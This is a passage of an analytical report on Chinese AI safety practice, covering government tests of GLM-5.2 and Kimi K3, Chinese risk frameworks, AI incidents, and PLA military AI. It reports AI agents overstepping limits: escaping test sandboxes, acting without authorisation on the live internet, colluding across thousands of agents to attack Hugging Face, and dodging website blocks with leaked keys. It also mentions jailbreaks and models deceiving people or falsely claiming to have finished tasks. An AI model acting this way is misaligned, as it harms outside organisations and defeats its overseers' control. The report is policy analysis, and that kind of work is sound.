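Governments have tested some Chinese models directly, so these findings don't depend on what developers disclose about their own work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluated GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and reports mixed results on safety.

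GLM-5.2 did well against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks and none succeeded. It then had an automated system invent new attacks for each model, and GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This looks like progress for Chinese developers, because in 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack than the leading American models.

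The safeguards against misuse were weaker. CAISI wrote 30 cyber requests with a plainly malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It usually still refused when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions). But it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to turn a known flaw in browser software into a working attack, without stating any bad intention. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

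The comparison is harder on Z.ai because CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it without any filters that Z.ai uses on its own service, but tested the American models with their companies' extra filters in place. This is still a reasonable test of what a stranger could do with GLM-5.2, because a stranger can download it too. The test even understates the danger, since people who run the model themselves can remove its refusals.

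When Z.ai released the model, it published coding scores but no test results of its own on cyber capabilities, hijacking or safeguards. Even if it ran such tests privately, anyone deciding whether to install the model had to wait three weeks for a foreign government's test results.

CAISI's stated role includes advancing American leadership in AI, so it has some reason to find fault with Chinese models. However, it reported GLM-5.2's good results on hijacking as plainly as its bad ones and described its methods in enough detail for others to check much of the work.

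### Kimi K3 and the British tests

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model together. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main experiments.

The first test used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in the engine that runs code inside the Chrome browser. A model gets a vulnerable copy of the engine and tries to build the most powerful attack it can, earning points at each stage. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest models reached it on about 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

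The other experiment simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

That single success is the most worrying of these results. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. A real company would be harder to attack than the simulation, which had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

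Moonshot published the weights anyway. That was defensible if it reasoned that criminals could already use better tools, though the testers found only four publicly released closed models that had completed the network attack. The danger from Kimi K3 was limited mainly because the model wasn't good enough at hacking, not because of Moonshot's safety work.

In August, Kimi K3 was reported to have escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, that AISI had built. Frontier Security, an American firm, was using the sandbox to assess the model's defensive skills. According to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), Frontier took the escape as a sign that the model's cyber controls were insufficient. But Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* points out that, unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's models,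 Kimi K3 didn't go on to hack anyone else's website or service.

An escape also depends on how good the sandbox is, and AISI was having trouble with containment. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes the institute's account of a test in late July, in which it ran 122 attempts at two cyber challenges and found 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised action on the live internet. AISI says the agents aimed some of this at real people and organisations, but those attempts failed and it knows of no harm. So Kimi K3's escape is evidence that the model doesn't reliably stay within limits, but it doesn't show that Moonshot was unusually careless.

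Moonshot's handling of a different problem is more revealing. In July, Mindgard, a British firm that tests AI security, got two Kimi models to bypass their restrictions and discuss biological weapons and assassinations. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* notes that the researchers didn't establish whether any of the information would work. Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July, wrote again about a week later and published a blog post on 12 September. Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, citing the BBC, reports that Mindgard said Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC had asked it for comment.

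Moonshot then said that it was reviewing the matter and welcomed outside testing, and that its models refused such requests at a high rate in its own evaluations. Those evaluations may be honest and still not show how the models respond to jailbreaks, because ordinary requests don't test for that. Jailbreaks affect every company's models, but if Moonshot left a warning about biological weapons unanswered for weeks, that was a failure it could easily have avoided.

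### Shanghai's yellow and red lines

The nearest Chinese equivalent to the framework that Z.ai promised in Seoul is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety group Concordia AI published in July 2025. For each kind of danger, it sets a red line, meaning a level of risk that nobody should accept, and a lower yellow line as an early warning. A developer whose model stays below the yellow line can release it normally and keep monitoring it. If the model falls between the two lines, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control access. If the model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

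The laboratory tested recent models against these lines the same month. It looked at seven dangers:

- cyberattacks
- help with biological or chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception and scheming
- self-replication
- AI research that escapes human control
- collusion between AI systems

No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled research. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models crossed it for deception and self-replication. The laboratory couldn't rule out that most models also crossed it for biological and chemical weapons.

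The admission about weapons is a good sign, since a laboratory that wanted only to reassure people would have left it out. But a yellow line is useful only if someone keeps testing against it, and the cyber result is now badly out of date. The laboratory reached it a year before Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company.

The framework also doesn't bind DeepSeek, Moonshot or anyone else. Its best chance of becoming binding may be through Zhou Bowen, who runs the laboratory and, according to ChinaTalk, also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. If a compulsory standard ever includes yellow lines, they will probably have come through him. His laboratory accounts for about a tenth of the papers in Concordia's database of Chinese frontier safety research, though it also builds its own models.

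### An association without a laboratory

The China AI Safety and Development Association launched in February 2025 around the Paris AI summit. It is the nominal counterpart of Britain's AISI but wasn't built to test models and publish the findings, as AISI can. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that its main job was to represent China in international discussions and advise the government. They saw few signs of a domestic role, such as independently evaluating frontier models.

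The association's members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a think tank under the industry ministry. ChinaTalk adds that the association has no budget or staff of its own. Its phone number and address are at Tsinghua. Some members test models, for instance on whether they would give users advice on making dangerous chemicals, but Singer and colleagues say the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. These members also check for answers that would harm China's image.

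The association does have influential people, including Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Singer and colleagues think that several of them are sincerely worried about catastrophe, but that the government backed the association mainly because it wanted a part in international discussions. If so, the association could help change what Chinese leaders think while doing nothing to check what Chinese companies release. With Kimi K3, for example, it was the American and British governments that published tests of its hacking ability within a week of its launch.

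### Why independent safety work lacks money

In other countries, independent groups do some of the work that companies and governments neglect. China has few such groups, and ChinaTalk described a shortage of money in October 2026. The country has enough wealth to fund this work, with 539 billionaires, and one or two enthusiasts could finance a whole field. But Chinese charities received only about $21 billion in donations in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total, and most of the money went to established causes such as health and education.

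Foreign money can't easily fill the gap. After the 2016 law on foreign non-profits, many Chinese organisations went from raising 80–90% of their funds abroad to raising 80–90% at home. A graduate who worries about AI risk can apply for one of a handful of jobs in state-backed institutes or do a poorly funded doctorate. ChinaTalk writes that for most, the subject is "more of a hobby".

The lack of money affects which problems researchers study. A small American non-profit can spend years on a problem that neither the US government nor the big developers take seriously, and some of these problems later turn out to matter. China's state institutes are more hierarchical and tend to work on what the government already considers important. ChinaTalk says that some of their work has great impact. But they are unlikely to publish a report that embarrasses a company the government is proud of.

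This explanation works much better for non-profits than for the developers. DeepSeek has its new funding, and Alibaba and Tencent are among the richest companies in China. Writing a safety framework and answering Mindgard's emails both cost very little compared with training a model. The law on charities can explain why nobody in China presses these companies about safety, but it doesn't excuse their failure to take these steps themselves.

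### What open weights change

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to investigate what OpenAI's escaped agents had done to its systems in July. It said it turned to GLM-5.2 after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. Forensic investigators need to ask what attack code does, and a cautious model can misclassify that as a request for help with an attack. CAISI criticised GLM-5.2 for working on exploits, but this is probably part of why it was useful to Hugging Face.

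Open weights also make it easier to check a model. CAISI ran its full set of tests on GLM-5.2, needing only the download from Z.ai. CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released, and they could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Open weights have an economic benefit too. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues against a British ban on Chinese open models because a ban would hurt firms that can't afford the largest American developers' fees. It cites an estimate by the investment firm a16z that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

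TC260 recognises that a developer can't repair every copy of a model. Moonshot can update its own service to fix the weakness Mindgard found, but an attacker can keep using the old version for years.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous the model is compared with what people can already get. A second-rate hacking model adds little to the tools that criminals have. But Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI found the gap between open and closed models in cyber skills has shrunk this year. By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. So if a closed model gains an alarming ability, defenders may have only a few months before anyone can download a model that matches it.

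The Hugging Face case is therefore a better argument for giving defenders capable models than for giving them to everyone. American companies could verify who the defenders are, remove some restrictions for them, and withdraw access if something went wrong. That would help a large company with good contacts more than a hospital in a country American companies have overlooked, and in July even Hugging Face ended up using the Chinese model. For models at GLM-5.2's level, a reasonable person could think the benefits of openness are worth the risk. The case for openness is much weaker for a model that can reliably attack a defended network, because the damage would be large and nobody could undo the release.

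Chinese companies seem to have begun making this distinction in the autumn, when some withheld model weights or removed cyber functions, though they may have done so because of the proposed export controls.

### How American developers compare

The worst known incidents of 2026 involved American companies, and no publicly known incident involving a Chinese model is as serious. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, reported in August that about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. Știrile ProTV reported that Meta's agents have also broken into online services. The index mentions an Alibaba agent that acted without permission, but the reviewers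 gave Alibaba credit for handling it properly.

American developers have also weakened their promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all pledged in some form to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the index's finding that all four have since weakened or dropped those pledges. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the reviewers, writes in the Future of Life Institute's online edition that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished their work only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time.

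Chinese practice should be compared with what American developers actually do, rather than with an American ideal. Z.ai broke a promise to publish a framework, but Anthropic also removed the part of its published framework that would have been hardest to follow.

The incidents don't show that Chinese developers are more careful. American models are better at hacking, so they can do more damage when a test goes wrong. American companies also test their models for hacking more, which creates more chances for a model to break out of a test. They disclose more too. The public knows about the Anthropic breaches because Anthropic announced them, and OpenAI let METR investigate the attack on Hugging Face. No Chinese developer has published anything comparable, so outsiders can't tell whether Chinese companies have had no accidents or haven't reported them. Researchers have seen the same kinds of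 bad behaviour in Chinese models under controlled conditions. Mint mentions experiments in which models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek deceived people, tried to get around restrictions or falsely claimed to have finished a task.

Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 have similar abilities, including in hacking, but Anthropic kept control of its model and could put filters around it, while Z.ai released a model that anyone could alter. Z.ai's release came four months later, which gave defenders some time to prepare, but it was still the riskier way to release that level of skill. The leading American developers are also well ahead on testing. However, they are building more dangerous systems, so being more careful than Z.ai or DeepSeek doesn't make them careful enough.

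### Can Chinese companies borrow safety work?

Martin Chorzempa describes Chinese companies as fast followers that let the Americans solve the hard safety problems and then copy the answers. If that strategy works, much of this would be less worrying. Small safety teams would be efficient, because companies can adopt safety measures they didn't invent.

Some safety work does spread this way. Researchers publish methods for training models to refuse harmful requests and for defending agents against hijacking. GLM-5.2 had good results on hijacking a year after DeepSeek had poor ones, which shows that a Chinese developer can catch up on a known problem, whether by copying or by its own efforts. Followers also benefit from warnings. Any Chinese company that read about Hugging Face learned that it should check its sandboxes before a large cyber test.

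Each model has to be tested separately. Anthropic's evaluations can show whether Claude will help with a biological weapon, but not whether Kimi will, because the two models were trained differently. Chinese developers have too often left this testing to a foreign government or a security firm.

Many American safeguards are separate programs that monitor a model's inputs and outputs on the company's own servers. A Chinese company can build the same thing for its chatbot, but anyone who downloads the model's weights can run them without it. Companies that publish weights therefore need other safeguards, which American companies have had less reason to develop.

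The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, may explain why Kimi K3 is relatively weak at hacking. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, Moonshot got some safety by accident, because Kimi K3 couldn't learn from answers that the American model wouldn't give. The effect wouldn't last once Moonshot trained the missing skills itself. Distillation also evidently didn't teach Kimi K3 to refuse, because it attempted every attack that the British and American testers set it.

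For the most serious dangers, there isn't yet a solution to copy. No company in the index got better than a D+ for existential safety, and reviewers called even Anthropic's plan "entirely inadequate". In July, the American developers couldn't keep their own agents inside a test. Someone also has to find a fix, publish it and get it into the next Chinese model before that model reaches the dangerous level, and a lag of about four months in cyber skills leaves little time. Copying the leaders is reasonable for problems they have already solved. For loss of control, a Chinese company that relies on copying is betting that the Americans will find an answer in time and share it.

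## Does China's record with other hazardous technologies predict an AI disaster?

Chinese developers disclose so little about their safety work that some analysts judge the country by how it has handled other risks, such as epidemics, high-speed rail and gene editing. In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley concluded from that record that "the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China". They worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and published the essay in Foreign Affairs six months after the release of ChatGPT.

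They set aside superintelligence and worried about accidents that could happen sooner. Trading systems could crash a market, as algorithms briefly did in 2010. A cyberattack could spread far beyond its target, as Russia's NotPetya attack on Ukraine did in 2017. They also mentioned drug researchers who used AI to generate 40,000 potential biochemical weapons in under six hours.

### The argument

Drexel and Kelley's case has three premises:

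1. A state in a hurry to catch up takes risks it could avoid.
2. Chinese officials hide bad news and handle crises badly, so small failures grow into large ones.
3. AI is a technology in which such failures could be catastrophic.

Analysts who see China's record as a warning cite its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 as evidence of haste, and they argue that a challenger usually accepts more risk than the country it is chasing. Their worst example is the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise quickly, in which about 30 million people starved between 1959 and 1961. A smaller example is the rush into commercial satellite launches in the 1990s, when a rocket hit a Chinese town and killed an unknown number of people.

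Drexel and Kelley also cite a 2022 Ipsos survey in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley told Joe Webster that this optimism isn't dangerous by itself. She worries about its causes, including what she and Drexel call "disaster amnesia", in which the state suppresses news of accidents, so the public can't demand change and the government doesn't have to learn from them.

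Drexel repeated the claim about China in *Catalyzing Crisis* (CNAS, 2024), written with Caleb Withers. They define a catastrophe as an event that requires the highest level of state response and whose effects are at first "unmanageable or mismanaged". By this definition, the same accident could be a catastrophe in one country and a lesser disaster in a country that handled it well. The prediction about China therefore depends at least as much on how officials behave as on how often engineers make mistakes.

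### The Wenzhou train crash

China built the world's largest high-speed rail network in a few years. On 23 July 2011, after lightning damaged signalling equipment near Wenzhou, one high-speed train ran into the back of another, killing 40 people. Workers buried part of the wreckage at the site, which caused public fury. That December, government investigators reported that the signalling equipment had serious design flaws and that the railway ministry had allowed its use without proper checks.

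The crash is good evidence of both haste and concealment. But Drexel and Kelley list it among scandals whose promised reforms had "limited impacts on public safety", and this seems wrong for the railways. In August 2011 the State Council ordered slower trains, safety inspections and a suspension of approvals for new lines. In 2013 it broke up the railway ministry, which had both run and regulated the railways. The network has since grown several times over without another crash on that scale.

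Passengers and bystanders posted about the crash before officials could control the story, and the reforms may have depended on that publicity. Drexel and Kelley point out that China's media are much more restricted under Xi. If they are right that public exposure forces reform, a similar accident today might lead to less reform.

### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to make them resistant to HIV. Drexel and Kelley say he probably failed and may have made the girls more vulnerable to other diseases. They attribute the case to a culture in which people find almost no fault with new technology.

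But He Jiankui worked in secret, so his case is weak evidence of what the government was willing to risk. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019. Since March 2021, implanting a gene-edited human embryo has been a crime in China, punishable by up to seven years in prison in serious cases. Although Drexel and Kelley stress that He went back to research after prison and that new legislation left loopholes, China went from weak rules to a criminal ban in a little over two years.

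But the ban came after the girls were born. Acting this late would be more dangerous with an open-weight model, because nobody can recall it once it has been released.

### Why bad news travels slowly

SARS and Covid-19 support the premise about concealment better than any other pair of cases. According to Drexel and Kelley, the government covered up SARS for about four months after the outbreak began in 2002, and the disease killed 774 people worldwide. China then spent $850 million on public health systems meant to prevent another cover-up, including an online system for reporting diseases. When Covid appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, local authorities punished Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned of a SARS-like illness. China did not acknowledge the risk of human-to-human transmission until 20 January 2020, when seven million people had already left the city.

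The government had identified the problem after SARS and paid to fix it, but reporting still depended on local officials who expected trouble if they reported bad news. The early-warning systems that Xi wants for AI could fail in the same way. A hotline between governments can also fail if one side doesn't answer. Thorbecke recalls that Beijing declined the Pentagon's call during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis, and she doubts that the new US–China channel for AI incidents will be enough.

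In the 2023 interview, Kelley said that relatively few people in China spoke up about AI's dangers and that whistleblowers had essentially no protection. The first point is out of date, now that Xi and Party journals discuss loss of control over AI. But a Party writer who discusses a danger in general takes much less risk than an engineer who reports a recent accident at his own company.

### Can AI make a government blinder?

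*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI can worsen an authoritarian government's ignorance of its own mistakes. Democracies learn whether their policies work from elections, opposition parties and the press. Authoritarian leaders restrict all three and rely heavily on statistics, which officials manipulate. During Xi's campaign against rural poverty, for example, some officials moved poor people into city apartments to improve the figures, but the people later fell back into poverty.

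AI learns from data that the state has already distorted, which undermines its appeal as a way for leaders to learn what the public thinks without letting the public criticise them. Suppose the police use arrest records to train a system that identifies likely dissidents. If they have mostly arrested members of one group, the system will flag more people from that group. The police will arrest some of them, and the new records will seem to prove the system right. Democracies can have this problem too, but people there can protest and go to court. Farrell and colleagues also worry about AI that deletes complaints from social media, because leaders then lose information about failing policies.

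Farrell and colleagues wrote just before ChatGPT's release, and chatbots probably strengthen their argument. The CAC requires public chatbots to give politically acceptable answers, so an official who asks one how a sensitive policy is going may get back the government's own claims. However, Farrell and colleagues don't give a case in which AI demonstrably misled China's leaders. Their theory is also more about bad government decisions than laboratory accidents, though it would matter for accidents if Beijing came to rely on AI to monitor AI risks.

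### Slowing down after someone else's accident

China has also tightened control of a dangerous technology before having a disaster of its own. Five days after an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant on 11 March 2011, the State Council suspended approvals for new nuclear plants and ordered safety checks on existing ones. It let new construction resume in October 2012 under stricter standards, but only on the coast for the time being.

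China was in a hurry to build reactors but still accepted a delay of about nineteen months after a foreign accident, which complicates Drexel and Kelley's argument. Other countries went further. CNAS (2025) notes that Japan halted all plans for new reactors and Germany shut down all 17 of its nuclear plants. Still, the Chinese pause shows that a foreign accident can change Beijing's plans for a technology it badly wants.

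The AI equivalent would have been a pause after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but China issued warnings and new guidance instead. One reason may be that the government can pause nuclear construction by withholding the approval each plant needs, while training an AI model in China requires no such approval.

### Problems with the comparison

Drexel and Kelley chose their cases because they ended badly. To show that haste makes disasters likely, they would also have to count hurried projects that went well, such as China's railways since 2011. The best reply is that nobody can make a fair count where the state hides failures. Drexel and Kelley also don't need to show that most hurried projects fail, because a single AI catastrophe could outweigh many successes. That risk is a good reason to worry about China, but it doesn't establish that China is more dangerous than other countries.

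Drexel and Kelley barely compare China's record with those of other countries. Before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers warned that its seals might fail in the cold, and managers in an open society overruled them. Fukushima, one of the two worst nuclear accidents in history, also happened in a democracy. Drexel and Kelley could answer that democracies investigate accidents better. This is plausible, and a public commission did expose the mistakes behind Challenger, but it would not by itself show that democracies have fewer accidents.

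Leaving out the comparison can also make American practice look safer than it is. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites the essay in its criticism of people who use talk of an AI arms race with China to justify abandoning proven safety methods. The citation is a little unfair to Drexel and Kelley, who say the United States itself faces a high risk of costly failures and should do more about safety.

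China's record of government failures may not apply to AI, because private companies build its leading models and DeepSeek's engineers don't depend on promotion within the Party as a Wuhan official does. But companies and officials can hide problems together. In August 2008 the dairy company Sanlu told officials in the city of Shijiazhuang that its infant formula was contaminated. The officials didn't report it to their superiors for more than a month, until after the Beijing Olympics. Six babies died and about 300,000 fell ill. Officials in a city that is proud of its AI company would have similar reasons to keep quiet.

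Loss of control differs more fundamentally from industrial accidents. After a train crash, investigators can examine the wreck and fix the signals before the next train runs. If people permanently lost control of a powerful AI system, they might have no chance to correct the mistake, so the ability to reform after accidents would help China, or America, much less. But the errors that come before a loss of control may be ordinary, such as a badly isolated test or an ignored warning. A country that hides small accidents is more likely to miss these errors, so the premise about concealment applies to advanced AI better than the premise about haste.

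### Would fewer chips make an accident less likely?

Drexel told Webster that it is worth keeping the most dangerous capabilities from China and that America's chip restrictions are "a step in that direction", though he added that nothing is foolproof. According to the interview's subtitle, the restrictions may reduce the probability of an AI disaster.

Some evidence supports Drexel's view of chips. A weaker model usually does less damage when it goes wrong, as Kimi K3's limited hacking skill suggests. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has also wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the kind of risk that Americans are debating, although he seems to want faster development. According to Thorbecke, he said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel those risks too, while acknowledging the need for balance.

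But the claim fits badly with Drexel's own premise in *Catalyzing Crisis* that countries slightly behind in a technology race take the greatest risks to catch up. The paper argues that China's belief that it is behind could therefore raise the danger. Chip restrictions help to keep China behind and leave its developers with less computing power for safety tests.

The restrictions could make accidents more frequent and still reduce the total harm. Suppose they halved the damage from an average accident but led hurried developers to have 50% more accidents. Expected damage would fall to 75% of its former level (0.5 × 1.5). If accidents doubled instead, expected damage would stay the same. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

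Restrictions on advanced chips probably make the worst accidents less likely for now, because those would require the most capable models. They do much less to prevent accidents with AI already in use on Chinese streets and in offices. Drexel and Kelley also note that developers can steal or copy advanced models and remove their safety features, which takes far fewer chips than training one from scratch.

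### The accidents so far

The clearest test of the argument on a Chinese AI product came on 31 March 2026, when about 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in the streets of Wuhan. iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), a commentary published a hundred days later, explains that the cars were programmed to stop where they were if they lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, as they did that day. This precaution is sensible for one faulty car but dangerous when a whole fleet stops on main roads. The commentary reports several rear-end collisions. One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road because neither the emergency button nor the phone in the car brought effective help. Police said nobody had reported injuries, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu.

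The authorities publicly acknowledged the failure and acted on it. Chinese media reported it, and police said a system fault was the likely cause. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* says that three agencies called in officials from cities with driverless cars and told local governments to review safety. Regulators also suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan and stopped issuing new licences until July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). The final draft of a mandatory standard, ready in June, would require a car to cope by itself when it loses its connection. Work on the standard probably began before the outage, so it may not be a response to it.

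There was still a good deal of secrecy. News of the freeze came from unnamed sources, the ministries didn't answer questions, and Baidu had not explained the cause of the failure when the freeze became public in late April. But driverless cars can fail like this outside China too. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) compares Wuhan with a less dramatic outage of Waymo's cars in San Francisco the previous December.

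Tencent's accident in the autumn was closer to what AI safety researchers fear. Its staff were using AI agents to evaluate other companies' models. The Straits Times' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026) reports that the agents made 2,818 recorded attempts to get information from Amap, Alibaba's map service, between 28 September and 8 October. They were looking for details such as which entrance most visitors to a zoo use. When Amap blocked them, they tried going through other websites and using access keys they had found in public code. Most attempts failed, and there is no evidence that the agents got past Amap's main defences.

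A group of researchers called Swarmchasers published these findings on 14 October. Two days later, Tencent acknowledged the behaviour and said it was tightening its network controls and its monitoring of agents. Tencent was apparently the first major Chinese company to admit to such an incident. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* describes Swarmchasers as an ad hoc group, most of whose members met at a San Francisco hackathon, and finds it remarkable that hobbyists are uncovering so much of this behaviour while the companies are not.

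In November, the American cybersecurity firm Dragos also exposed a problem at MiniMax. It had sent AI services nearly two million requests containing secret web links. The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says* reports that someone repeatedly opened links that had reached MiniMax, even when the customer had asked for no data to be stored. One link turned up weeks later in a chat channel on a Chinese workplace app. MiniMax then said its security system had been collecting links and opening some to check for threats, and that this had stopped. This was a failure of data security, not an AI system escaping control, but again the public learned of it from a foreign researcher.

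None of these companies kept up a long denial like the one over SARS. But Tencent and MiniMax had little to gain from denial, because foreigners had already published evidence. Swarmchasers could see Tencent's agents only because the agents were active on the open internet. An accident inside a company's own network would leave far fewer traces for outsiders to find.

The incidents known up to early December 2026 don't support the claim that AI accidents are most severe in China, since the worst involved American companies. They don't refute it either, because Chinese models have been less capable of serious harm. It would be a mistake to treat the lack of reports of comparable accidents in China as proof of a cover-up, since then no evidence could count against the claim. The claim would have much better support if a Chinese company or official were found to have known of a dangerous AI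 failure and concealed it while the harm grew, but no such case has come to light.

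## Is China more cautious with military AI?

The known Chinese AI accidents involved taxis, web browsing and leaked links. A failure in a weapon or an early-warning system could kill people or start a war, and the public would be less likely to hear about it. The CAC's rules cover services for the public, not the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Analysts therefore have to judge the PLA's caution from its writings and purchases, and from what China's diplomats are willing to sign.

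### What "intelligentization" means

Chinese military writers divide modernization into three overlapping phases, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. Mechanization gives the military modern vehicles, ships and aircraft, and informatization links them through networks. Intelligentization adds AI, which is meant to help commanders strike more precisely and understand a battle faster than the enemy does.

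Xi called for progress towards AI-enabled warfare at the 2017 Party Congress. The defence white paper of July 2019 then said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". It also admitted that the PLA had not finished mechanizing and warned of a growing technological gap, so a fear of falling behind was part of the policy from the start.

Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, examined how Chinese officers imagine using AI. He read about 370 articles on military theory published in 2023 in the PLA Daily, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the armed forces. Of these, 132 dealt with military AI, including 40 on decision-making, 27 on unmanned weapons and 14 on "cognitive domain operations", which means influencing what enemy soldiers and civilians think and feel.

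Some of the writers expect AI to take over command in stages. At first, a commander asks a language model about similar battles in history. Later, the model drafts reconnaissance and firing plans from the commander's guidance, and eventually AI dominates decisions from planning to combat. One argument for this is that AI beats 90% of people who take the American bar exam, so it could also surpass most commanders. But the bar exam doesn't test how well someone makes decisions when an enemy is feeding them false information.

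### What the PLA is trying to buy

Procurement notices are better evidence than theory because they show what military units want companies to build. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and focuses on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting.

Many requests were for software that combines data from satellites, drones, radar and sonar to find ships or vehicles. The PLA was especially interested in detecting submarines, where the United States has an advantage. Other units wanted AI to read news and social media and predict unrest and political crises. One wanted a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Another wanted a library of faces, voices and scenes, in at least ten languages, for making deepfakes.

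The targeting requests dealt mostly with finding, identifying and tracking targets, rather than choosing or firing a weapon. This may not indicate restraint, because Probasco and colleagues left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later studies and had no access to classified documents. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the same researchers also found tests of AI for unmanned combat vehicles.

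Many of the contracts were small and gave the company only three to six months, which is reasonable for a prototype but too short to build and properly test something soldiers could rely on in a war. The requests don't show whether the PLA discards most of what it gets back, as a careful army would, or puts it into service, as a reckless one would. At least some of this work went ahead, since CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* counts 2,857 AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years.

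The PLA has also turned to commercial language models. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes 2025 requests for DeepSeek models to help command groups of unmanned vehicles and to support "psychological attack". One unit in Anhui wanted a cyber training range that would use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack". Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of such documents from a six-month period. Reuters could not verify all the tenders, according to its report carried by the Taipei Times (2025).

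The PLA didn't need DeepSeek's agreement for any of this, because the company's models are open-weight. DeepSeek's poor record on published safety testing matters for the military too, because officers who give one of its models control of drones have to find out for themselves how it fails. McFaul and Bresnick use these documents to argue for tighter chip controls, but they acknowledge that they can't tell from them how widely the PLA has adopted AI.

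### What worries Chinese military writers

Chinese officers and defence scholars have written about many of the dangers that worry Western critics. In the 2023 articles, Takagi found warnings that unmanned weapons could escape control, strike first by mistake or kill civilians indiscriminately. Some writers feared that fighting could move faster than political leaders can decide, escalating a crisis without anyone intending it. Sam Bresnick found similar fears in more than 50 earlier Chinese academic articles. According to CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, many of those experts thought the escalation could become nuclear.

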